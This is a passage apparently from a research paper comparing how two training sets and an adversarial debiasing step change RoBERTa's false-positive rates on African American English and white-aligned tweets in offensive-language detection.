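With the labels merged into two classes, offensive and not, changing the training data had a larger effect than the adversary. After ordinary training on the first set, RoBERTa wrongly flagged 4.4% of AAE tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned ones. After ordinary training on the second set, it wrongly flagged 6.2% and 7.7%. False alarms thus became more common in both dialects, the disparity reversed, and accuracy fell from 94.2% to 91.2%. But the share of tweets that were offensive but not flagged halved,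 from 2.8% to 1.4%.
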